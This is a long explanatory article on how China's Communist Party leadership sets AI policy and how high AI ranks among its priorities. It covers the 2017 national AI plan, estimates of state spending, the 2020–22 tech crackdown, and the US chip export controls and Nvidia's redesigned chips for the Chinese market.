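# Has China's leadership made AI a top national priority, and what does that mean for the race with the United States?

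## How China's leaders set priorities, and how outsiders can tell

China has had a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Chinese companies have since built models that rank among the best in the world, though behind the strongest American ones. The United States government has restricted sales to China of the chips these models depend on. Many commentators describe the two countries as racing. China specialists disagree about how hard the country's leaders are pushing AI and what they want from it.

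Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "priority", since Chinese leaders announce many priorities. AI is a top-level priority only if the highest leaders attend to it personally, organise and pay for it, and put it ahead of goals that conflict with it. Checking this requires knowing who those leaders are and what they let outsiders see.

### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party governs China, and the ministries carry out its decisions. Every five years a Party congress elects a Central Committee, which had 205 full members in 2022, according to Przychodniak's *China after the Fourth Plenum of the Central Committee* (2025). The committee meets at least once a year, in a session called a plenum. The Politburo ranks above it and normally has about two dozen members. It has had 22 since October 2026, according to ANI's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's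 purge deepens*. The Politburo's inner group is its seven-member Standing Committee. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, chairs the Standing Committee's meetings and sets their agendas, as Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* explains. Three of its other members come up repeatedly in AI policy: Premier Li Qiang, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, and Cai Qi, who is Xi's chief of staff.

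Party commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries. Each is a group of senior officials who settle policy in one field and make the ministries follow it. Ding chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in 2023 to direct science policy. The commission approves large national research projects and reviews spending, and it seems to meet about once a quarter, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024). Cai heads the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the internet and which Xi used to chair.

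The State Council, under Li Qiang, formally belongs to the government and not to the Party. It issued both the 2017 plan and, in 2025, the AI+ initiative, a programme for spreading AI through industry, services and government. But real political power lies with the Party, which works through reporting lines and through committees inside the ministries, writes Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy. He divides the detailed work among four bodies roughly like this:

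| Body | Work on AI | Senior leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency | Coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the AI+ initiative | Ding Xuexiang |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces the binding rules on algorithms and models | Cai Qi |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans and funds research, and houses the office of the science commission | Ding Xuexiang |
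| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and technical standards | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |

Outsiders pieced much of this together from indirect evidence. Sheehan reports that the leadership gave the NDRC its coordinating job after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but never announced it. He has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs leads a government-wide working group on AI, but he cannot confirm it. One public sign of the NDRC's role is that it has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023. Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation, which seems the right way to treat any chart of this kind.

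### What the public record is worth

According to the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Party texts, public discussion of Standing Committee agendas is rare, but the Party often publicises the subjects of Politburo meetings. The Politburo generally meets once a month to review proposals and check progress. It also holds study sessions several times a year, which China watchers follow most closely.

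A study session takes months to prepare. The Party's Central Policy Research Office picks the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval, according to the East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020). Officials then choose an expert and revise the lecture with him. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, cites a professor who needed more than three months to prepare for a 2013 session, and reports that there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The expert lectures for about 80 minutes, the members discuss for 30, and Xi closes with about ten minutes of remarks. State media publish a summary of those remarks but not the lecture or the discussion.

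After three rehearsals, a study session is unlikely to surprise anyone in the room. ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor argues that the organisers pick lecturers who will say what Xi already expects, and that sessions mostly settle and publicise a view instead of producing a new policy. The sessions are still useful evidence, because officials in the ministries often study and cite what Xi said on subjects relevant to their work. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* records that when two agencies issued guidance on blockchain in 2021, they referred to his speech at a 2019 study session. But few people would now list blockchain among Xi's chief aims, so a single session is weak evidence that a subject will remain a priority.

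The published summary of a study session is also selective. In June 2026 the Party published two volumes of Xi's works on Party-building, including several texts from study sessions as far back as 2012. The state news agency Xinhua's guide to the volumes, *《习近平党建文选》第一卷、第二卷主要篇目介绍* (2026), describes these texts as "part of" his speeches. Some of the 102 texts in the volumes had never been public before. The Party released another of Xi's speeches, on the long struggle between socialism and capitalism, six years after he gave it, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's speech shows China's Communist Party is still haunted*. Official media also gave much less detail in English about the 2018 study session on AI, so DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) supplied a full translation of the summary. A phrase that appears in a summary is therefore one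 the leadership wants officials to hear, but Xi may also have used phrases in the room that the summary leaves out.

Formal plans carry more weight than remarks because they assign work. The most authoritative text is the report that the general secretary delivers to the Party congress. Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* treats it as the text on which all later plans must be based, but it comes only every five years, and the next congress will meet in the second half of 2027. China also issues five-year plans, a practice it borrowed from the Soviet Union. It adopted the first in 1953, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. Each plan goes through a long approval process. For the 15th, the Politburo called a plenum in July 2025 and discussed the main issues in September, the Central Committee approved the Party's proposals in October, and the Politburo reviewed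 the full draft in February 2026 before it went to the legislature in March. Heilmann, a political scientist who studied this planning cycle with a co-author, argues that it shapes the incentives and resources of officials at successive levels, and that it helps explain both the successes and the failures of Chinese policy.

Five-year plans are long and mention nearly everything the government cares about. Every plan since 2016 has mentioned AI, so a mention alone shows little, but a change in where AI appears or how it is described may show a good deal. The 2021 plan listed AI as one of seven frontier fields of science, according to the timeline in *人工智能发展的中国之道* (2026), published by the Beijing news site Qianlong. The proposals for the 2026 plan, by contrast, called for carrying out the AI+ initiative across the board. A State Council plan on a single subject is easier to interpret because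 it usually sets targets and makes a particular ministry responsible for meeting them. The science ministry was the main implementer of the 2017 AI plan, and the NDRC has that role for AI+.

Xi's speeches carry high authority, but reports of them tend to include his praise and leave out the rest. In January 2026 he told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation", and in the same speech, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), he warned provincial governments against reckless spending on it. The warning would probably matter more to an official drawing up a budget.

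Praise for AI from anyone below Xi is even weaker evidence of its priority. In October 2026 Ding told a group of foreign executives and scholars that AI was "a key force driving a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Xi had called AI "an important driving force" of practically the same revolution eight years earlier, at the 2018 study session. Officials are expected to repeat such formulas, called *tifa*, word for word. RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* describes the leaders' announcement and the bureaucrats' repetition as a "call-and-response cycle", in which an analyst learns most when somebody breaks the pattern. Ding's repetition shows that the formula is still in force, but not how much anyone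 in Beijing would give up for AI.

Official silence is just as hard to interpret. Goodrich found almost no public reference linking the science commission to AI or semiconductors, but thought it was almost certainly working on both in private. The government has not published its long-range science plan for 2021 to 2035, and he expects it never will. Parton's guide for foreign analysts, *China watching in the 'New Era'* (2022), describes the restraints on open information under Xi as increasingly harsh.

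### Five tests of a priority

Given a record like this, it makes sense to look for several kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together.

One sign is how the leaders use their own limited attention. The Politburo held five study sessions in 2025, according to *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a table of them from the Party newspaper's site, People's Daily Online. One was about AI, and the others covered public security, the rules on officials' conduct, the adaptation of religion to Chinese conditions, and the governance of online life. None of the nine sessions in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, was about AI. (The table has no entry for the thirteenth session, held between February and May 2024.) But *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, counts AI as the only frontier technology to have had two sessions to itself, in 2018 and 2025. In the summary of an ordinary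 Politburo meeting on the economy in April 2026, as reported in Sing Tao Headline's *中央政治局籲深入整治「內捲式」競爭 全面實施AI+行動* (2026), AI takes up a few clauses in a long list that also covers housing, local government debt, jobs and pig prices.

A second test is whether the leaders give AI an institution with a powerful person at its head. This evidence is firmer but arrives late. In December 2023 Asia Society's *Technology* (2023) described it as possible that Xi would direct the new science commission himself, and it later emerged that he had left the post to Ding. Cai Qi also took over the cyberspace commission in 2023, but this became public only the following year, when the South China Morning Post reported it. Goodrich takes Ding's appointment as a sign that Xi wanted someone who knows science, since Ding trained as an engineer and spent nearly two decades in materials research and its administration.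 A more sceptical reader could point out that in 2023 Xi still chaired the commissions on economic reform and on military use of civilian technology, but was apparently willing to hand over science.

The third sign is money, though Chinese spending figures need careful reading. Much of the state's support for technology runs through guidance funds, which are government-backed and buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. A fund's announced size can be far from what it has invested. Local governments also spend heavily, often to follow the latest signal from higher authorities. TechRadar reports that an earlier push of this kind left national data centres with idle computing power. The useful details are therefore who paid, whether the money was spent, and whether spending on AI grew faster than spending on other things.

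The fourth and most demanding test is whether leaders will give up something else they want. The Party's recent treatment of household consumption shows why this test is needed. At the end of 2024 the leadership declared expanding domestic demand its top economic priority, and officials repeated this for most of a year. But when the October 2025 plenum set goals for the new five-year plan, consumption came fifth, the same place it held in the previous plan, as Brookings' *Assessing China's fourth plenum* observes. For AI, the competing goals include control over what citizens read, restraint in local budgets, and independence from foreign suppliers. Chip purchases put that last goal in sharp conflict with AI progress. Buying every foreign chip available would help China build the best possible models next year, but a government that wanted its own chip industry might tell companies to buy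 fewer.

The last test is what kind of AI the leaders want. Many people in the American industry aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Beijing might rank AI very high but want the widest possible use of good-enough systems in factories, hospitals and government offices. A push for AGI would concentrate chips and talent in a few laboratories, while a push for broad use would spread them out and reward adoption. ChinaTalk judged that Xi gave no particular emphasis to AGI at the April 2025 session, though it also saw in his call to plan computing resources nationally the sort of mobilisation that a push for AGI would probably need. This test concerns the leaders' aims rather than how much they care about AI, so its result can differ from those of the other four.

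### Chips, compute and export controls

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a company adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text or images well. To run it, the company's computers calculate with those numbers again for every word a user receives. Both tasks require processing power, usually called compute. Ordinary processors are too slow, so companies use AI chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200 or Huawei's Ascend series, which do many multiplications at once. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough, and Chinese chipmakers have trouble getting that memory.

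The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. But it needs a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes about 20 of them just to hold the model, and many more to serve a large public.

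More compute lets a company train bigger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. A company short of compute has to choose among these. It can make up some of the shortage with cleverer methods, but how much is one of the main things analysts argue about.

Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The American controls on Chinese AI limit both the finished chips that China can buy and the manufacturing equipment and memory with which it could make its own. Chips already in China keep working, so the effect builds up gradually as American companies move to newer hardware and Chinese companies cannot. The common measure is the capability gap, which is how many months earlier the best American models reached the level that the best Chinese models have now.

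It remains unclear how high AI ranks among the aims of Xi and the people around him, and whether the restrictions will slow China permanently or only for a few years. If Chinese chipmakers can catch up within a few years, Beijing's willingness to fund them may decide the outcome of the race. Otherwise, even a leadership that put AI above everything else would be limited to the compute it could get.

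## 2014 to 2022: a national AI plan, then a crackdown on technology companies

The Chinese government put large sums into chips before it had a national plan for AI. In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry that aimed for Chinese factories to supply half of the chips used in China by 2020, according to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016). Local manufacturers were short of money, according to the trade newspaper Digitimes, so the government set up an investment fund, which analysts call the Big Fund, with money from the Ministry of Finance and state-owned banks and companies. The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion) in its first round and 204.1 billion in its second, in 2019, according to Fortune (2024). Local governments also set up chip funds, and METI, Japan's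 trade and industry ministry, put their budgets at around 333 billion yuan in 2017.

Fortune calls the results of these early efforts mixed, with notable failures and corruption scandals. Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into Big Fund III to Boost Chip Development* (2024) adds that corruption investigations led to a reset of the fund. The Big Fund is still a useful comparison because it shows how Beijing acts when it badly wants an industry. It finds contributors, collects the money and sets a numerical target. AI had nothing like this in 2014. Two years later the government issued a three-year AI plan as part of "Internet+", a campaign to spread the internet through other industries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the plan as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. But AI was not a separate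 item on the first list of 15 national science "megaprojects". The science ministry added it as the sixteenth in May 2017, according to CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank.

### The plan of July 2017

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan two months later, on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its goals in three steps:

| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
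|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council claimed that China already led the world in recognising speech and images and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. But it admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

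Most of the plan is about uses of AI in farming, courts, hospitals, elder care, traffic, policing and defence. The industry targets in the table measure sales, not what models can do. General AI comes up once, in a box listing eight areas of basic theory, and the translation of the phrase is disputed. The Chinese term, *tongyong*, can mean "general" or "general-purpose". DigiChina's translators wrote "common AI data models" in 2017. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates the same words as "general artificial intelligence mathematical models" and concludes that the plan made generalisable intelligence a core research target. A commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* prefers "general-purpose artificial intelligence" but thinks the phrase is ambiguous.

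Whichever translation is right, the State Council attached no date or ministry to the phrase, but it did set dated monetary targets for the size of the industry. The 2017 plan therefore suggests that the leaders wanted AI to be widely used. The better evidence for Jamestown's position comes from 2020, when the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their support was a real commitment to general AI, but it was limited to one institute.

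The institutions responsible for AI are mixed evidence that it was a top national priority. The State Council put overall coordination under an existing group of senior officials in charge of science reform, which handled AI as one subject among several. It also created an AI Plan Implementation Office inside the science ministry and a committee of expert advisers, but AI did not have its own commission under a senior leader.

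Other parts of the government then wrote their own plans. The industry ministry's three-year programme included some concrete measures of progress up to 2020 (DigiChina, *Translation*, January 2018). Provinces and cities competed with one another by announcing strategies, building research parks and offering subsidies, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Some of the help was modest. The start-up iDeepWise won a state-backed competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash and 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in research subsidies over three years, according to CSET.

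The science ministry also relied on companies that were already working on AI. It based its first open AI platforms on Baidu for self-driving cars, Tencent for health care and Alibaba for smart cities, according to Plaintext Group's *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research*. Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) and The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) both report that these companies had invested heavily well before the government set its targets. The plan encouraged a private boom that had already begun, so it does not deserve credit for everything Chinese AI companies achieved after 2017.

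### Xi's remarks in October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising the government on the 2017 plan. Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning other technologies would follow it, and said that developing it faster would help China gain the initiative in global scientific competition. According to DigiChina, he wanted China to control the critical technologies itself and to pay close attention to its shortcomings. He asked scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI.

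The rest of the summary is closer to the 2017 plan. Xi said China's advantages were its huge supply of data and its large market, and he wanted research to follow demand. He called for more AI in schools, hospitals, housing, public security and government decisions, and for laws and ethical rules that would keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". Jamestown concedes that he never used the term AGI, but argues that his emphasis on theory and original breakthroughs presupposed the ambition to build it. That seems a stretch, because according to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese leaders at the time mostly understood AI through particular applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation.

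The summary contained little that the State Council had not already published. What was new was that Xi himself had said it, and that he told officials at every level to study AI and increase their support. Six weeks earlier he had sent a letter of congratulations to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. This is good evidence that he was paying attention to AI in 2018, but Jamestown dates his next major intervention on AI to April 2025, six and a half years later. The record looks more like a burst of interest around the launch of a plan than a sustained personal campaign.

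### The start-up boom

Foreign observers paid most attention to China's share of global funding for AI start-ups, which rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, compared with 38 percent for the United States. The figures come from the data company CB Insights, which put the world total at $15.2 billion, according to China Daily. FashionNetwork's *China is aggressively executing AI vision* (2018) repeated the claim that China was "clearly beating the US", but also reported that China had only 9 percent of the deals, which undermines that claim.

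China's lead in 2017 came from a few very large investments. ABI Research, a market research firm, counted $4.9 billion from 19 Chinese deals that year and $4.4 billion from 155 American ones, according to ATM Marketplace's *China edges out US in AI investment* (2018). The average Chinese deal was about nine times the size of the average American one. The lead lasted only a year, and ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* gives the United States 52.3 percent of the world total in 2018. In 2019 Chinese AI companies attracted $5.4 billion in disclosed private investment and American companies $25.2 billion, CSET's Zachary Arnold writes in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*. A Beijing investor told the South China Morning Post, in *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*, that he and his peers had sensed a bubble in late 2018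 because most AI projects had not performed well.

The databases differ on whether Chinese investment rose or fell just after 2017. Arnold shows it falling sharply for two years. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) shows it rising from $11.5 billion in 2017 to $17.9 billion in 2018, then dropping to $10.6 billion. Different definitions of an AI company probably explain much of the discrepancy.

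Such figures also leave out most of what matters for judging the leadership's priorities. The series behind Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), for example, excludes government funding, companies' internal research and all publicly traded companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The 48 percent figure reflects private investors' views, some of them foreign investors, of a few Chinese start-ups in one year.

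### What the state spent

The largest claims about state spending were much higher. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not explain her method or say that the money was public or for research. Acharya and Arnold (2019) pointed out in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* that commentators nevertheless compared her estimate with the Pentagon's research budget.

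Acharya and Arnold, both at CSET, tried to estimate how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development in 2018. The finance ministry's accounts showed 436.7 billion yuan of public research and development spending but did not separate out AI, so they estimated its share from two programmes that publish more detail. AI made up about 1 to 3 percent of grants for basic research. For applied research, they read the descriptions of 594 sub-projects in government funding calls. They counted 85 that mentioned AI, robotics, autonomy or "smart" systems, but only 22 that met a strict definition of AI. After adjusting for the money involved, they put AI's share of applied research at 3 to 10 percent.

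They had to guess at military spending. The accounts contained 308.8 billion yuan of science spending with no stated purpose. As an upper limit, they assumed that all of it was military, that 60 percent of it was research, and that up to a tenth of this research concerned AI. Their total for civilian and military AI research was 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan, or $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They had very low confidence in this range and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude. Still, the estimate is enough to rule out, with some confidence, spending of tens of billions of dollars a year. It is roughly the scale of what the American government planned to spend in 2020.

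A second estimate is far lower. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study written for the American government, found $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that matched Washington's definition of non-defence AI research. The American government budgeted $654 million for 2020 under the same definition. But Colvin and colleagues call their number a lower bound, and the two main programmes they could examine account for only about a tenth of China's non-defence public research. They thought nobody could credibly estimate the rest.

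Both teams warn against relying on the sums that Chinese governments announce for guidance funds. Colvin and colleagues cite Tianjin, a northern port city that announced a $15 billion AI fund. Observers compared the fund with annual American research budgets, although the money was local, was not specifically for research, had no yearly schedule and did not appear to have been spent.

A government sets up a guidance fund by pledging some capital and inviting banks, companies and private investors to add several times as much, but they often don't. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might have invested in AI, with targets totalling $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, and at that rate these 48 would have raised at most about $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of their capital in a year, as the Big Fund did, they spent about $40 billion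 in 2018. Most of that went to other technologies, so the AI portion was perhaps $2 billion to $8 billion. This estimate is generous, and it covers business investment of all kinds.

Later research suggests that the state funds had more influence than one would expect from the amounts. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds spread their money over more of the country than private funds did and chose companies that looked weaker before the investment. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors tended to follow the government funds. Among AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71 percent got the government's first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the same paper. The summary leaves open whether the innovation justified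 the cost.

These funds had been multiplying since before the 2017 plan, though, so their growth should not be read as a sign of enthusiasm for AI. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) traces the shift to a reform of China's budget law. The 2017 plan set aside no new money, and the State Council told officials to make full use of existing funds and let the market take the leading role. Judged by money, AI in this period ranked below chips, which had a dedicated national fund that met its fundraising target. Both estimates of public AI research spending cover only 2018, so nobody can say whether it grew faster than spending on other research.

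### The crackdown

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some technology companies. The government also wiped out most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

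Among these companies, Alibaba mattered most for AI. It had designed its own AI chips, and the science ministry had chosen it to build the platform for smart cities. Alibaba's fine was larger than the low end of Acharya and Arnold's estimated range for all public spending on AI research in 2018.

New rules on algorithms came at the same time. The Cyberspace Administration of China had played only a small part in AI policy until 2020, but by then hundreds of millions of people were getting their news and entertainment from recommendation algorithms. An algorithm that picks stories for each user can push the Party's chosen headlines off the screen. The agency's rules of March 2022 required companies to be more open about their algorithms, give users control over personalisation and promote "positive energy". Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, requiring labels for AI-generated content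 and real-name registration. Singer and Sheehan judge that many provisions were too vague to enforce. But the rules led platforms to let users switch recommendations off, and they created a compulsory register of algorithms that regulators later adapted for chatbots.

It is hard to tell how much the crackdown hurt Chinese AI. Venture investment in Chinese AI companies more than doubled during its first two years, from $10.6 billion in 2019 to $23.3 billion in 2021, according to PitchBook. It then fell to $12.1 billion in 2022. China also had long pandemic lockdowns that year, and its economy grew only 3.1 percent, so it is unclear how much of the fall the regulators caused. Venture figures also don't measure any damage to research inside Alibaba.

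The crackdown shows that the leaders wanted political control and accepted harm to the companies that built AI. It is less clear that they knowingly accepted harm to AI itself, and a sacrifice is evidence of people's priorities only if they know what they are giving up. Singer and Sheehan report that many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, and thought strict rules would not slow it much. They may even have expected the rules to steer companies towards more useful work. If so, the leaders did not think they were trading AI for control. Still, the national AI plan did not protect the main private companies building AI, and a leadership that put AI above nearly everything else would probably have taken more care.

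### Does policy swing with confidence?

Singer and Sheehan explain the crackdown as one phase of a cycle in which Chinese leaders relax control and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, then tighten control again when they feel strong. The economy matters too, since a government can more easily punish companies in good years. They call the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" and those from 2020 to late 2022 the "Crackdown Era". The first began with the 2017 plan, in which the government admitted China's weaknesses. By the second, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, China published more AI research than any other country, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021. A third phase, of catching up, began after ChatGPT and the American chip controls of October 2022.

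The account fits the broad outline and explains why the same government could promote Alibaba in 2018 and punish it in 2021. The timing fits less well. A strong economy may have helped the crackdown continue, but it cannot have started it. Singer and Sheehan date the change to early 2020, when the pandemic had just hit. Growth that year was 2.3 percent, and regulators stopped Ant's listing before the strong figures for 2021 existed.

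The leaders were confident about cameras but, at the same time, anxious about chips. The Dutch government had already withheld permission for ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machine. Beijing raised the second round of the Big Fund in 2019 and then adopted an economic strategy built around self-reliance, which Singer and Sheehan list among the political priorities behind the crackdown. An analyst who can decide afterwards whether to emphasize the confidence or the anxiety can make either a loose or a strict policy look predictable. The theory needs a measure of the leaders' confidence that does not depend on the policies it is meant to explain, such as internal assessments or speeches from before a change of course.

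Confidence in AI also doesn't easily explain why the government treated tutoring companies more harshly than Alibaba, since they had nothing to do with China's position in AI. Their treatment suggests a general campaign against private wealth and influence, which reached the AI companies because they were rich and influential. Singer and Sheehan do mention Xi's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality, but if that was the main cause, confidence in AI was at most a reason not to hold back.

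A simpler explanation for the algorithm rules is that governments regulate a technology once many people use it. The 2017 plan had already scheduled the first AI laws for 2025, and Xi asked for legal controls in 2018, during the supposedly permissive phase. When China suddenly looks weak while its people are using more AI than ever, we would expect Beijing to keep tightening if rules follow use, but to loosen if Singer and Sheehan are right. A tightening that lasted through such a period would count heavily against their explanation.

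## Late 2022 to 2024: the response to ChatGPT and the American chip controls

In the autumn of 2022 two events damaged the Party's belief that China had nearly caught up with the United States in AI. On 7 October the American government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote and answered questions far better than anything a Chinese company had shown. The Chinese economy was also having one of its worst years in decades. Any of these may have contributed to the policies that followed, and their effects are hard to separate.

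### What Washington restricted

American officials were trying to slow Chinese chipmaking well before 2022. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The machine cost about $150 million and used extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits on silicon. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department checked whether it could block the sale itself. It could do so only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, and they did not, so officials turned to persuasion. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019, and White House officials gave Rutte an intelligence report in July. ASML's licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch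 government did not renew it. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but the American ambassador soon confirmed the pressure on the record, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required any company in any country to get a licence before using American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Because every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, the rule cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. It forced Huawei's chip design subsidiary out of the market for several years, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

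The rules of October 2022 used the same method against a whole country. Sellers needed a licence in these cases, among others:

| What they were selling to China | When they needed a licence |
|---|---|
| AI chips | The chip did at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more |
| Equipment for processor factories | The factory made chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean finer circuits) |
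| Equipment for DRAM factories, which make working memory | The factory made chips at 18 nanometres or below |
| Equipment for NAND factories, which make storage | The factory made chips with 128 layers or more |

The rules limited data exchange between chips because a large model needs many chips working together. This left China free to buy powerful chips for video game consoles. Officials would presume that licence applications should be denied, so the licence requirement for AI chips was close to a ban. The factory limits affected a production line that was already running, since SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, even if the equipment came from other countries.

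The Bureau also restricted chip design software and parts for Chinese toolmakers. When news of the chip restrictions came out in September 2022, critics objected that they would help Chinese chip designers in the long run. Nvidia had an estimated 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, partly because programmers relied on its CUDA software, and without Nvidia those customers would have to buy Chinese chips. CSIS replied that Chinese designers could not use this opportunity without good design software and factories able to make their chips, so the rules had to be this broad. If the equipment controls failed and Chinese factories could still get the tools, the critics would probably be right.

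The official purpose was narrower than these measures suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) refers to nuclear weapons design, faster military decisions and the surveillance of citizens. It also mentions China's goal, set in the 2017 plan, of leading the world in AI by 2030. CSIS argues that Washington had given up trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept buying them through shell companies and building supercomputers with them.

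Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks before the rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also described a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking American technology. He was speaking of technology in general, and for AI the description was a large exaggeration. CSET estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 was at most $8.4 billion.

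### Closing the gaps

Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the limit. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which had the same calculating power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, so Nvidia could sell it without one. Nvidia modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

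In October 2023 the Bureau removed the condition on data exchange and adopted a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The old limit of 300 trillion operations per second, at 16 bits each, comes to 4,800. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800, as the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported at the time.

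A buyer could still get around a limit like this by combining several smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would score about 2,500 but have the same score per square millimetre as the whole chip. The Bureau therefore also restricted chips scoring 1,600 or more if their score per square millimetre reached 5.92. The A100's figure is 6.04, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), so half an A100 would still need a licence. Nvidia responded the next month with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast high-bandwidth memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was still useful to Chinese companies.

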